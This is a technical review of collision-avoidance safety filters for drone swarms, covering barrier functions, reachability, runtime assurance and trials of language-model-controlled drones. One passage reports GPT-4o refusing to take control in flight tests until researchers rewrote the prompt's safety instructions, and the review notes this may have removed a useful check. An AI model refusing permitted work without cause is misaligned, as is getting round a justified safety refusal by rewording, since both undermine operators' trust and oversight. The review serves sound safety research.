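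| 20 m | 7.5 m/s | 4.7 m/s² | 6.4 m/s |
| 12 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s² | 2.9 m/s |

The simple cap is tighter at 12 m but much too loose farther out, where drones with weak brakes have to start slowing down.

One computer can solve this problem for the whole fleet, but the computation and communication grow with the number of robots. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt therefore also describe a version in which each robot solves a smaller problem and the more agile robot in a pair takes a larger share of the avoidance. For the two types of delivery drone, which brake at 1.71 and 1.02 m/s², the shares would be 63% and 37%.

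### Reachability analysis

Another method is to compute every state a vehicle could reach and reject any action that could lead to an unsafe one. Suppose a neighbour flies at 20 m/s and can accelerate by up to 4 m/s² in any direction. In two seconds it will be within 8 m of the point 40 m ahead of its current position. With D = 10 m, the filter would reject any path that brings its own drone within 18 m of that point at that moment. Lin and colleagues' verifier for cars applied this idea by covering everything the other cars could do within set limits.

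The set's radius grows with the square of the time, from 32 m after four seconds to 128 m after eight. A filter that predicts far ahead soon classifies almost every path as unsafe, so it has to recompute the set often and predict only as far ahead as a safe stop requires.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works out the states from which a vehicle can still avoid danger. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method assigns each state a value equal to the smallest margin to danger the vehicle will ever have if it is controlled as safely as possible from then on. The states with values of zero or more make up the largest possible safe set, so a filter based on this set can leave the main controller as much freedom as safety allows.

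The drawback is the amount of computation, because the standard method calculates the value on a grid of states. For two drones at the same height, the relative position and velocity are four numbers, and 100 grid values for each makes 100 million points. In three dimensions there are six numbers and a trillion points, and a third drone raises this to 10²⁴ points. Neural networks can approximate the value in such cases, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is. Predictive safety filters avoid computing the whole set by planning a short path from the current state, for example one that ends in a hover well away from every neighbour.

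### Velocity obstacles and potential fields

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a loss of separation within a chosen time if the other vehicle kept its present velocity. If a neighbour hovers 100 m away and the minimum separation D is 10 m, every velocity in the set points within 5.7° of the straight line to the neighbour. If the neighbour is moving, the whole set shifts by the neighbour's velocity. The drone chooses a velocity outside the set, usually the one closest to its planned velocity.

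The method is fast and needs no map of the airspace. *LSwarm* (Arul, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2019) computed velocities for 50 drones in milliseconds on eight processor cores. It builds on optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in which two vehicles each make part of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. ORCA gives a sufficient condition for avoiding collisions but assumes that positions and velocities are known exactly, so LSwarm adds a filter for measurement errors. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt point out that assuming constant velocities severely limits the available manoeuvres.

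Artificial potential fields are older and simpler. The goal pulls the drone towards it, and each obstacle pushes the drone away, more strongly the closer it is. The drone follows the sum of these forces, which may point towards a nearby obstacle. Suppose the push falls with the square of the distance, and a drone has one neighbour 11 m to its left and three about 12 m to its right. The combined push from the right is about two and a half times the push from the left, so the drone moves left, towards a neighbour that is only 1 m beyond the minimum separation D of 10 m.

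In general, a potential field pushes vehicles apart without guaranteeing a minimum distance. But Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, prove that any such field can be turned into a control barrier function, although not every barrier function can be turned into a potential field. In their simulations and flights with a real quadrotor, barrier functions avoided obstacles better than potential fields did.

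### Runtime assurance and when to switch

Runtime assurance combines an unverified main controller with a monitor and a fallback controller that engineers trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

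The fallback can be much simpler than the main controller, which makes it easier to verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller is complex, but a secondary one based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor has to recognize when a vehicle that is still within its limits can no longer avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. A monitor that waits until the limit is reached will always switch to the fallback controller too late.

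A common switching rule, the Simplex filter, looks one step ahead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states it as follows:

- If the proposed command leads to a state in the safe set at the next step, pass it on.
- Otherwise, use the fallback's command.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s towards one that hovers, and the minimum separation D is 10 m. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop the drone, so it must take over while the gap is at least 60 m. The monitor checks every half second, during which the drone covers 10 m. At 70 m, the monitor predicts a gap of 60 m at the next check and passes a command to hold speed. At 60 m, it predicts 50 m, so the fallback takes over at once and the drone stops 10 m away. A command to accelerate to 22 m/s would fail the check at 70 m, because stopping from that speed takes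 60.5 m, which with D makes 70.5 m.

A rule that switched at 30 m, three times the minimum separation, might look cautious. The drone would hit its neighbour at 12.6 m/s.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in the safe set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In its case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. Drones can use the same general idea by keeping a complete escape path that has already been checked, and accepting a new command only if they can find another safe path from where that command leads.

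Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that switching to a fallback controller interferes only at the edge of the safe set. But if the main controller keeps steering towards that edge, control can flip back and forth between the two and make the motion erratic. A filter based on a control barrier function, which chooses the closest allowed action, starts correcting earlier and does so more smoothly.

The fallback must also take over when the main controller stops sending commands. Du and Chan describe systems in which the last setting stays in force after a call to a language model fails, so a drone last set to fly at 20 m/s keeps flying at that speed. A filter that checks the drone's actual motion at every step, not just each new command, would catch this.

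An advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers do not need to verify the filter again each time the main controller changes, so an operator could replace a language model without repeating that verification. But Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

### When the vehicle does not behave as calculated

The proofs use equations to describe the vehicle, so their guarantees hold only if those equations are accurate enough. If the drone in the last example carries a heavier load than usual and brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop, but the monitor still switches at 60 m. The drone hits its neighbour at 6.3 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

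Engineers usually solve this by calculating with a range of possible behaviour instead of one value. If they know that braking never falls below 3 m/s², the monitor can switch at 77 m. That restores the guarantee, but it makes the drone keep a larger gap on every flight, even when its brakes work well.

Control barrier functions give some protection against small errors. If a gust pushes two drones to 9 m apart when the minimum separation D is 10 m, h is −19, and the condition requires them to separate at 1.1 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues show that a controller that meets this condition returns the system to the safe set, but the drones have already broken the hard limit.

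### When positions are wrong or out of date

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, tested how position errors affect two methods of avoiding conflicts. Two simulated drones had to stay at least 50 m apart. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity once a second, and each message had an 80% chance of arriving. The drones checked for conflicts up to 15 seconds ahead.

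One method used a velocity obstacle, which is a set of forbidden velocities, and each drone chose the smallest change of velocity that would take it out of that set. The other, Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), predicted where the drones would be at their closest approach and pushed them apart along the line between those positions.

In the hardest case, both drones flew at 20 knots (10.3 m/s) on converging courses only 2° apart. With position errors, the drones ended up less than 50 m apart in about 96% of the velocity-obstacle runs, compared with less than 2% of the MVP runs. When the courses differed by 30°, both methods generally kept the drones well apart.

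The geometry explains much of the difference. On nearly parallel courses the drones close at only about 0.36 m/s, so they start the test about 58 m apart, and a position error of a few metres can reverse which side each drone appears to be on. The smallest velocity change that would resolve the conflict is tiny, and an error in the next reading can reverse it. MVP makes the predicted distance at closest approach much larger than zero, so later readings tend to give the same avoidance direction.

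The result is bad for this version of the velocity obstacle, but not for every version, since a larger protected zone would have allowed for some of the error. Even so, a rule that aims for just enough separation leaves no margin for measurement error. Rahman and colleagues conjecture that the most robust method is always the one that maximizes the distance at closest approach, and they want further tests of this.

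The simulated position errors also seem smaller than stated. Rahman and colleagues assume that 95% of errors are within 30 m, but they use a spread of 6.1 m in each direction, which puts 95% of them within 15 m. Drones with the stated accuracy might therefore do worse than the simulated ones.

Errors also affect detection. When a conflict was exactly 15 seconds away, a single check found it less than half the time. The drone checks again a second later, when the conflict is closer, so it has more chances to detect a conflict it missed. For drones on course to pass at 45 m, just inside the limit, Rahman and colleagues calculate a 0.3% chance of never detecting the conflict with a look-ahead of 5 seconds, and 0.03% with 7 seconds. These figures assume that errors in successive readings are independent. Satellite positioning errors often last longer than a second, and repeated checks would then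 help less.

A barrier function can allow for position errors by adding them to the minimum separation, D. If each drone's position may be off by up to 30 m, ensuring a true separation of 50 m requires a measured separation of 110 m. But if 30 m is the accuracy at the 95% level, one reading in 20 is off by more than that, and the guarantee would not cover those readings.

Old data have a similar effect. Du and Chan note that controllers in a network act on estimates of their neighbours, which can be late or missing. If one broadcast in five is lost at random, a drone will miss three in a row about once every two and a half minutes. By the time the next one arrives, the drone's latest information is four seconds old. A neighbour that has been accelerating at 4 m/s² since the last broadcast received is then 32 m from where it would have been at constant velocity. The filter therefore needs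 to track the age of each reading and widen its margin accordingly.

### When no safe action exists

A filter can choose the best allowed action only if one exists. When several drones are close together, there may be no allowed action, even if each pair has a safe solution. For example, a drone might have to move left to avoid one neighbour and right to avoid another.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (Horaira, 2026) measured how often this happens. Simulated drones had to arrange themselves into a picture, such as a star, without a central planner. Some drones dropped out without warning, and messages were often lost. Each drone had a radius of 1 unit, so two drones overlapped if their centres came within 2 units.

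The safety filter drew a line halfway between a drone and each of its neighbours. It kept the drone on its own side of every line, with a buffer for the drone's radius and for random errors in its motion. The remaining area was the drone's safety cell. If two drones stay in their cells, they cannot overlap, and the filter does not need either drone's planned path.

Horaira proved that drones cannot collide, even when some join or drop out, as long as new drones appear far enough from the others and each filter always finds a point in its cell. All of 720 runs had collisions without the filter, and none did with it. Across all experiments that combined Horaira's own controller with the filter, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, each time for one or two steps.

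In all five runs, the filter had repeatedly encountered an empty cell. Random motion can leave two drones slightly closer than their buffers allow, so both have to back away. In a dense crowd, other drones may block them on every side. When no move meets all its conditions, the filter picks the one that breaks them least. Four of the five runs were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The fifth had only 34 drones but four times the usual random motion.

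The overlaps were at most 0.015 units. For Horaira's example of a drone with a radius of 0.25 m, that is less than 4 mm. An operator would normally set the minimum separation well above the width of the drones, so such a breach would break a hard constraint without necessarily causing contact.

The same filter had more trouble when other programs decided where the drones should go.

| Program that assigned the drones' places | Runs | Runs with an overlap | Smallest distance (minimum 2) |
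|---|---|---|---|
| Horaira's controller | 21,088 | 5 | 1.99 |
| Tuned rival whose claims to a place expire | 12,004 | 7 | 1.97 |
| Central planner | 4,742 | 2 | 1.96 |
| Rival whose claims never expire | 4,262 | 46 | 1.66 |
| Horaira's controller with parts removed | 8,712 | 130 | 1.75 |

The programs did not all face the same mix of tests, so their rates are only roughly comparable. But the two worst had overlaps in more than 1% of runs, compared with 0.02% for the full controller. Both left many drones waiting in the same place, where the filter was most likely to have no safe action left. A filter that works well with one controller may therefore work less well with another.

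The simulated drones were also easier to control than real ones because they moved in two dimensions, knew exactly where their neighbours were, and could stop within a single step. Horaira lists designing a filter that is provably safe in jams as an open problem.

When braking is limited, a vehicle can have no safe action left even with perfect information. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) let their controller violate the barrier condition slightly, with a penalty, so that it always has a solution. Raising the penalty shrinks the violation, but part of it remains because the robots cannot brake any harder. The paper proves an upper limit on the violation and enlarges the safety margin to absorb it. This is more careful than relying on a penalty alone, because the actual minimum distance remains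 a hard limit.

### When other vehicles do not cooperate

Many proofs assume that both vehicles run the same filter. The function by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, for example, adds together the braking of both vehicles. It therefore allows two of the weaker delivery drones to approach each other at a combined 9.0 m/s when they are 30 m apart, because together they can stop closing within 20 m. If one keeps its course and speed, the other needs 40 m, even if it starts flying backwards as soon as it has stopped, so they collide at about 4.5 m/s.

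Horaira's filter has the same weakness, since a drone that ignores the halfway line can fly into a neighbour's cell. ORCA has it too, because a drone that makes its share of the velocity change may still be on a collision course if the other drone doesn't make its own.

A filter can instead assume that the neighbour will not cooperate, or even that it will move in the most dangerous way it can. This requires larger distances, and dense traffic may not leave room for them. Assuming cooperation is reasonable within one operator's fleet but much less safe with a light aircraft, a bird or another company's drone, so a filter may need different margins for different neighbours.

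### Deadlock, detours and caution

Two drones that meet head-on can get stuck while staying safely apart. Each has a command to fly straight ahead, and the safety filter picks the closest allowed action, which is to do so more slowly. The cap on closing speed approaches zero as the gap approaches 10 m, so the drones end up facing each other about 10 m apart. Moving sideways would let them pass, but the filter never picks it because slowing down is always a smaller correction. The deadlock can become a safety problem later, when the batteries run low.

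*FORMULA* (2026) reports that cautious barrier conditions can block robots in narrow passages that they could physically get through. Its software detects when these conditions have almost stopped a robot and shifts the robot's target position. The filter stays in force throughout, which is safer than loosening it until the robot moves. Horaira's drones add a sideways movement after being blocked for more than six steps. Rostomyan and colleagues instead specify in advance how much each robot should yield to each of the others, and derive conditions under which no deadlock can occur.

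Detours and slower flight are harder to avoid. Horaira's swarm took 14–23% longer to form its picture with the filter than without it. That seems a small delay to accept when every run without the filter had collisions, but the delay will be longer in heavier traffic. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt note that as robots become more crowded, a team spends more time avoiding collisions and less on its task. An operator may then be tempted to reduce the margins, leaving less allowance for weak brakes, position errors and old data.

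### A cap on handovers

A filter cannot check every limit from geometry alone. A cap on handovers depends on past handovers, so the filter needs to count them. If the cap is six handovers in any ten minutes, the filter can store the times of the last six and refuse another until the oldest is more than ten minutes old.

The operator also has to decide in advance what a drone should do if a refused switch leaves it on a fading link, just as runtime assurance needs a working fallback. The drone could turn back towards its current station, wait until it can switch again, or land. When only one switch is left, the filter could also refuse it unless the link is about to fail.

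Catching the problem earlier is better still. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a check of whether a command leaves enough of a limited budget to complete the rest of the mission. Most runtime assurance checks only for immediate dangers such as collisions. If a drone had two handovers left on a route that needed three more, the budget check would fail now, even though the drone had not yet broken the cap. The drone would have more time to change its plan than the car in front of the wall.

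A drone can stay within its handover budget by slowing down. Suppose it has to switch every 1.5 km and is limited to six handovers in ten minutes. At 20 m/s it would make eight, but at 15 m/s it would make six. Slowing down also reduces the gap to any drone behind, so the separation filter has to check the speed change as well.

The two limits can also conflict. If a drone receives its neighbours' positions over the same radio link, refusing a handover may cut off the data that the separation filter needs. The operator then has to decide which limit takes priority. It would usually make sense to let the drone exceed the handover cap, which would mean that the cap is not a hard constraint.

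## Trials with a separate safety layer around the model, and what regulators require

Many tests of a language model with a safety filter don't include a run of the same system without the filter, so they cannot show how much the filter contributes. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included this comparison, using a simulation in which one drone chased another among five spherical obstacles. A language model, Qwen-max in this test, chose the pursuing drone's general direction of flight and could look up tactical advice in a database. A filter using a control barrier function then checked a whole cone of directions around that choice, because the drone might not follow it exactly.

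| Filter | Tactical advice | Episodes in which the drone caught its target | Episodes without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 80% | 85% |
| On | Off | 55% | 90% |
| Off | On | 70% | 45% |
| Off | Off | 50% | 60% |

The filter raised the share of episodes without danger from 45% to 85% when the model had the advice, and from 60% to 90% when it did not. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each was measured over 20 episodes. If so, the first increase is probably real, but the second could be due to chance. The advice helped the drone catch its target, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that it also encouraged riskier flying when there was no filter.

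Even with the filter, 10% to 15% of episodes included some danger, although the paper describes the check as provable. One possible reason is that the filter checks only the general direction. When it finds that direction hazardous, a language model plans the detailed avoidance manoeuvre, and the paper describes no further check on that plan. Runtime assurance would use a simple, verified controller for the manoeuvre instead.

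With the same filter, the share of episodes without danger also varied by model, from 65% for the small Qwen3-8B to 85% for Qwen-max and GLM-4.5. The samples are small, but a filter that guaranteed safety would give 100% for every model.

### A reachability filter around GPT-4o

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee. In this study, GPT-4o set the forward speed and turning rate of a wheeled robot, which is a lower level of control than most LLM controllers have. The model received the robot's position and heading, its distance readings and the goal's location, and planned three steps ahead.

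Before each step, the filter computed every position the robot might reach under the plan, using 600 steps of recorded motion instead of a hand-written model of the robot. If any of those positions touched an obstacle, the filter adjusted the planned speeds. If it could not find a safe adjustment in time, the robot followed its last safe plan, which ended in a stop.

The proof assumes the robot starts in a safe position, where it can stay put. After that, it either has a new plan that passed the check or still has the old one, so it always has a safe way to stop. The proof also assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that the recorded data give valid limits on how the robot behaves. Because traffic moves, the result does not yet apply to separation between moving vehicles.

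The simulated robot, a TurtleBot3, had no collisions, and a real model car, a JetRacer, also avoided the obstacles in its path. Hafez and colleagues do not give the number of runs and include none without a filter. They compare their filter with a simpler one that looks only one step ahead. The simpler filter needed 0.5 m of clearance from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for theirs, and still failed to prevent some collisions.

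Each check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and planned steps. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 11 cm in 0.22 seconds. A drone at 20 m/s would travel 4.4 m in that time, so it would need a faster check or a larger margin.

The prompt also made the model more dependent on the filter. GPT-4o tended to reply with a speed of zero, so the team told it that the lowest allowed speed was 0.1 m/s. If the model obeyed, only the filter could stop the robot, because it could still set the speed to zero.

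### Why SkySim's drones came closer than 0.8 m

In *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro turns a command such as "form a circle" into one target position for each of 3, 10 or 30 simulated palm-sized drones. This took an average of 34 seconds with 3 drones and 50 seconds with 30, and occasionally took more than 100 seconds. A potential-field algorithm, which runs 20 times a second, then steers the drones to their targets and pushes them apart when they come within 0.8 m of each other.

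The paper calls 0.8 m a hard safety constraint, but it is only the distance at which the push begins. When the team sent ten drones to a single point, some of them came slightly closer than that. The formulas make this unavoidable. Each drone flies towards its target at a speed, in m/s, equal to its distance from the target in metres. Two drones a distance d apart also push each other away at 2(0.8 − d). If both have the same target, each ends up d/2 from it, and they come to rest when

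d/2 = 2(0.8 − d),

which gives d = 0.64 m. They would stay there until they received a new command. More generally, a drone can come to rest short of its target only if another drone pushes it back, and there is no push at 0.8 m or beyond. Shibu and colleagues describe the dip as brief, but by these formulas it should last as long as the command does.

No drones touched in any test. Each has a radius of about 5.5 cm, so a distance of 0.8 m leaves a large buffer before contact. An operator could set a much smaller true minimum and use the potential field to stay above it, but the formulas do not guarantee that minimum either. The tests also assume perfect position data, and none was run with the field off for comparison.

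The model may output positions that are too close together, because its published instructions include the number of drones and a minimum height but no minimum spacing. For example, if 30 drones followed the sample command to form a circle with a radius of 2 m, neighbours would be 0.42 m apart. Ordinary code could measure the distances between the targets and reject the plan before any drone moved. SkySim already uses this kind of check to reject targets outside the permitted flight area.

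### A guarantee about formations

The guarantee in *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers something else, in a system with three layers. A person gives an instruction, such as to follow a group of cars in a grid. A language model turns the instruction into positions for the drones and checks at fixed intervals whether the formation still matches it. Between those checks, a conventional controller on each drone corrects that drone's position relative to its neighbours.

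Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the formation error E, which measures how far the drones' relative positions are from the intended ones. If t is the time since the last check, then

E(t) ≤ E(0)·exp(−λt) + (w/λ)·(1 − exp(−λt)).

The limit on the error approaches w/λ, where w is the largest disturbance, for example from wind, and λ depends on which drones are close enough to sense each other.

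Drones can collide even while their formation error shrinks. Suppose two drones hovering 2 m apart receive a command from the model to swap places. Under the published control law, with no other drones or targets nearby, their relative position moves in a straight line through zero, from 2 m on one side to 2 m on the other. They therefore collide halfway, even though the error shrinks as the theorem predicts.

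The prompts do not prevent this. They include an instruction not to put several drones in the same place and another not to correct small numerical deviations. In simulation, 24 drones split into groups to follow three cars and then re-formed. The results show how the formations changed but do not include how close the drones came to each other. A run without the lowest layer is impossible because that layer moves the drones.

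### When the model writes the limit

A language model can also supply the limit that a filter enforces, and the filter will then enforce any mistake the model makes in that number. If an operator says "keep 50 metres" and the model records 50 feet (about 15 m), two drones could pass 16 m apart without setting off an alarm or being logged as a violation.

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) tested this kind of translation with a wheeled robot. GPT-4o turned instructions such as "maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" into a short form with fields for the type of limit, the object, the distance and the maximum speed. Software located the object in camera images. The filter then simulated many possible movements and overrode the robot's planner when the planned path would leave too little margin.

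GPT-4o translated the instructions correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is the right response to an unclear limit. None of the attempts produced a wrong limit without a question, but they covered only 12 instructions, five times each. If the five attempts at an instruction always succeed or fail together, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is 22%.

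Some instructions had no number at all. For "stay away from chairs", the model has to choose the distance itself, and the filter enforces whatever it chooses. One safeguard is to have the software read the number back to the operator. Another is to set a fixed minimum in ordinary code:

enforced distance = the larger of the fixed minimum and the model's number.

The model could then make the limit stricter but never weaker than the fixed minimum.

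When the filter had the right limit, the robot kept its distance in all ten simulated runs with distance limits. When the filter only prevented collisions and did not receive the spoken limit, the robot never kept the required distance. With speed limits, such as moving slowly around a bed, the robot complied in 93% of runs. Feng and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, because the filter tries a limited number of movements over a short period.

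*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a larger role in specifying the safety problem. For a simulated car on an icy road, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-Chat defined the safe region and stated how slippery the road was likely to be. A conventional program then chose steering and acceleration to keep the probability of staying in that region above a set level (90% in one set of tests), which is a weaker requirement than a hard constraint.

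When the user wrongly said that the road was dry, the models passed on a friction value of 0.82 to 0.90, although the true value was 0.3 to 0.4. Safety rates were still 94% to 100% because a separate estimator corrected the value using measurements. If the initial value and each measurement are equally uncertain, the estimator averages them. For example, ten measurements of 0.35 bring an initial value of 0.9 down to 0.40.

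Measurements cannot correct a wrong limit in the same way. A car can measure how slippery the road is, but not how far from the centre of its lane it is allowed to drive. Measurements could also show that a drone's brakes are weaker than modelled, but not that the operator wanted 50 m of separation instead of 15 m.

### Relying on the filter

A filter can keep a vehicle safe even when a poor controller keeps pushing against the limit, but the vehicle makes less progress. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the robot failed to reach its goal in up to 20% of runs, depending on the type of limit, because the filter kept overriding the planner. This rate was highest for vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs". The planner was conventional software that already took the limits into account, so a controller that ignored them might get stuck more often.

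*Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) reports trials of a runtime-assurance module that checked a small drone's path against restricted zones and other air traffic. In a narrow air corridor, the module made many small corrections and there were no violations. In another scenario, it predicted a conflict with an aircraft, moved the drone east and then let it finish its mission. Harris, who presented the trials at a workshop, works at SAIF Autonomy, which makes the module.

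These trials provide little evidence about language models. Harris mentions a language model only in a third scenario, a search, so it is unclear whether one was in control in the corridor. The slides do not report the number of corrections, the minimum distances, any results without the module, or the model's name.

Harris's requirements are more useful. The module should record every intervention and its cause, and should not switch back and forth rapidly. The language model should have the restrictions available when it plans, and should be able to handle a refused command, because otherwise it might keep repeating the same unsafe command.

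### Models that only interpret commands

Some designs avoid much of this reliance by giving the language model no control over motion. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026), an operator speaks to a group of drones. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes the words, and a small language model, Rnj1, selects one of 13 commands and the drone or team it applies to. Other software would plan the motion.

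The language model can still misunderstand the operator. The test used 10,000 synthetic commands with 11 accents. It was deliberately hard, with the drone's name removed from 15% of commands and another 5% corrupted. The system identified both the command and the drone correctly in 70% of cases with clear audio and 63% with background noise. Whisper, the speech recognizer, often confused "two" with "too" and "red" with "read", although the language model corrected many of these errors.

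The more serious errors triggered a critical command, such as landing, that the operator had not given. The reported rate of these catastrophic failures was 0.074 with clear audio and 0.153 with noise. Without instructions to correct words that sound alike, the rates were 0.320 and 0.414. The design requires the operator to confirm critical commands, so the operator might have caught some of these errors.

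Limiting the model to commands makes the result easier to check, because a screen can show "drone two, land" before the drone acts. This limit does not ensure separation, because if the wrong drone changes altitude, it may enter another drone's path. The planning software or a filter has to prevent that conflict. Ameri and colleagues tested only the voice system, so they have no results on separation.

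### How operators use language models

In the available accounts from operators and military programmes, other software also handles fast control. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026), a study with US Air Force funding, is the most detailed. GPT-4o divided waypoints among three winged vertical-takeoff drones. ArduPilot, a conventional autopilot program, flew the drones to the waypoints. Human pilots launched the drones and stood by to intervene.

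In two of the four flights, GPT-4o refused to take control after take-off on the grounds that safety conditions were not met. An error in the reported altitude may have caused the refusals, but changing the code did not solve the problem. The team then revised the safety instructions in the prompt, and the model accepted control on the fourth flight. The paper does not establish whether the refusals were mistaken. If they were justified, rewording the prompt could have removed a useful safety check.

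The refusals had not come up in extensive simulation. In the first flight, wind caused one drone to miss its last waypoint. The drone then did not start its automatic return, so a person had to take over. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that such systems need deterministic safety logic, ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. They do not report how close the drones came to each other.

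*Swarm-GPT* (2023) uses a similar division of work for drone shows. A language model proposes waypoints to match a piece of music, and a conventional planner turns them into collision-free paths. An operator can watch the result in simulation and ask for changes before the drones take off. The team presented the system at three live events.

In December 2025, the US defence company Shield AI described a runtime-assurance layer between its Hivemind autonomy software and an aircraft's flight controls (Shield AI, 2025). The layer intervenes if the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft. This shows how one military supplier handles complex autonomy software, but it does not involve a language model flying an aircraft.

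Hobbyists can now test a model with a separate safety layer. In the December 2026 blog post *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) describes having Claude search a room for a picture on a wall. Claude chose each move from a camera image, and a separate program blocked any move that would end within 0.35 m of an object it had detected. Claude took 5.6 seconds per decision, and a full step took about 9 seconds. That pace can work for a small indoor drone that moves one step at a time. The post offers an anecdote and two videos but does not measure safety.

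### What standards and regulators require

Aviation standards allow for software that nobody can fully verify. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper, describes runtime assurance as an emerging way to use such software, including machine learning, in aircraft. ASTM (F3269) and NASA have both published guidelines for it. A language model could be the untrusted controller in this arrangement, but the trusted monitor would have to be separate from the model's prompt, because the model would interpret any rule placed there to restrain it.

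Detect-and-avoid standards focus on how well the whole system performs, so a system that included a language model could qualify in principle. Its developer would have to show a low enough risk ratio in a large set of encounters. Stating the minimum distance in the prompt would not count as evidence. The reductions in near mid-air collisions that Sharifi and colleagues achieved with supervised fine-tuning would not count either, because the researchers compared a trained model with an untrained one, whereas a risk ratio compares the system with taking no avoiding action.

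In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, though the final rule may differ. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. Operators would use approved data services to avoid planning routes that conflict with those of other drones, and manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted. An instruction in a language model's prompt would not meet any of these requirements by itself, because it doesn't detect aircraft or coordinate routes.

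The March 2024 edition of EASA's guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems to later editions. Developers must define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data and tests cover those conditions. This would be difficult for an operator using a general language model over the internet, because the operator may not know what data the model was trained on or when the provider changes the model.

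In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, a UK study, instructors applied a demanding separation standard. They expected an agent's commands to keep aircraft apart even if it issued no further instructions. One of the two agents followed hand-written rules and the other searched for the best set of routes; neither was a language model. After revisions, the rule-based agent passed in planning, coordination and general control, but still failed in safety.

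The assessment comes from the regulated training of human controllers. Any agent that can operate the simulator could take it, including a language model, but passing would not authorise an AI system to control real traffic. The team plans to discuss formal approval with the regulator.

The same standard could apply to an LLM controlling a drone. Suppose the model commands the drone to accelerate towards a crossing, and its plan is to slow the drone down three seconds later. The drone will keep its distance only if the model's next command arrives in time and is correct. Under the instructors' standard, the first command would be a failure even if the drone did slow down.
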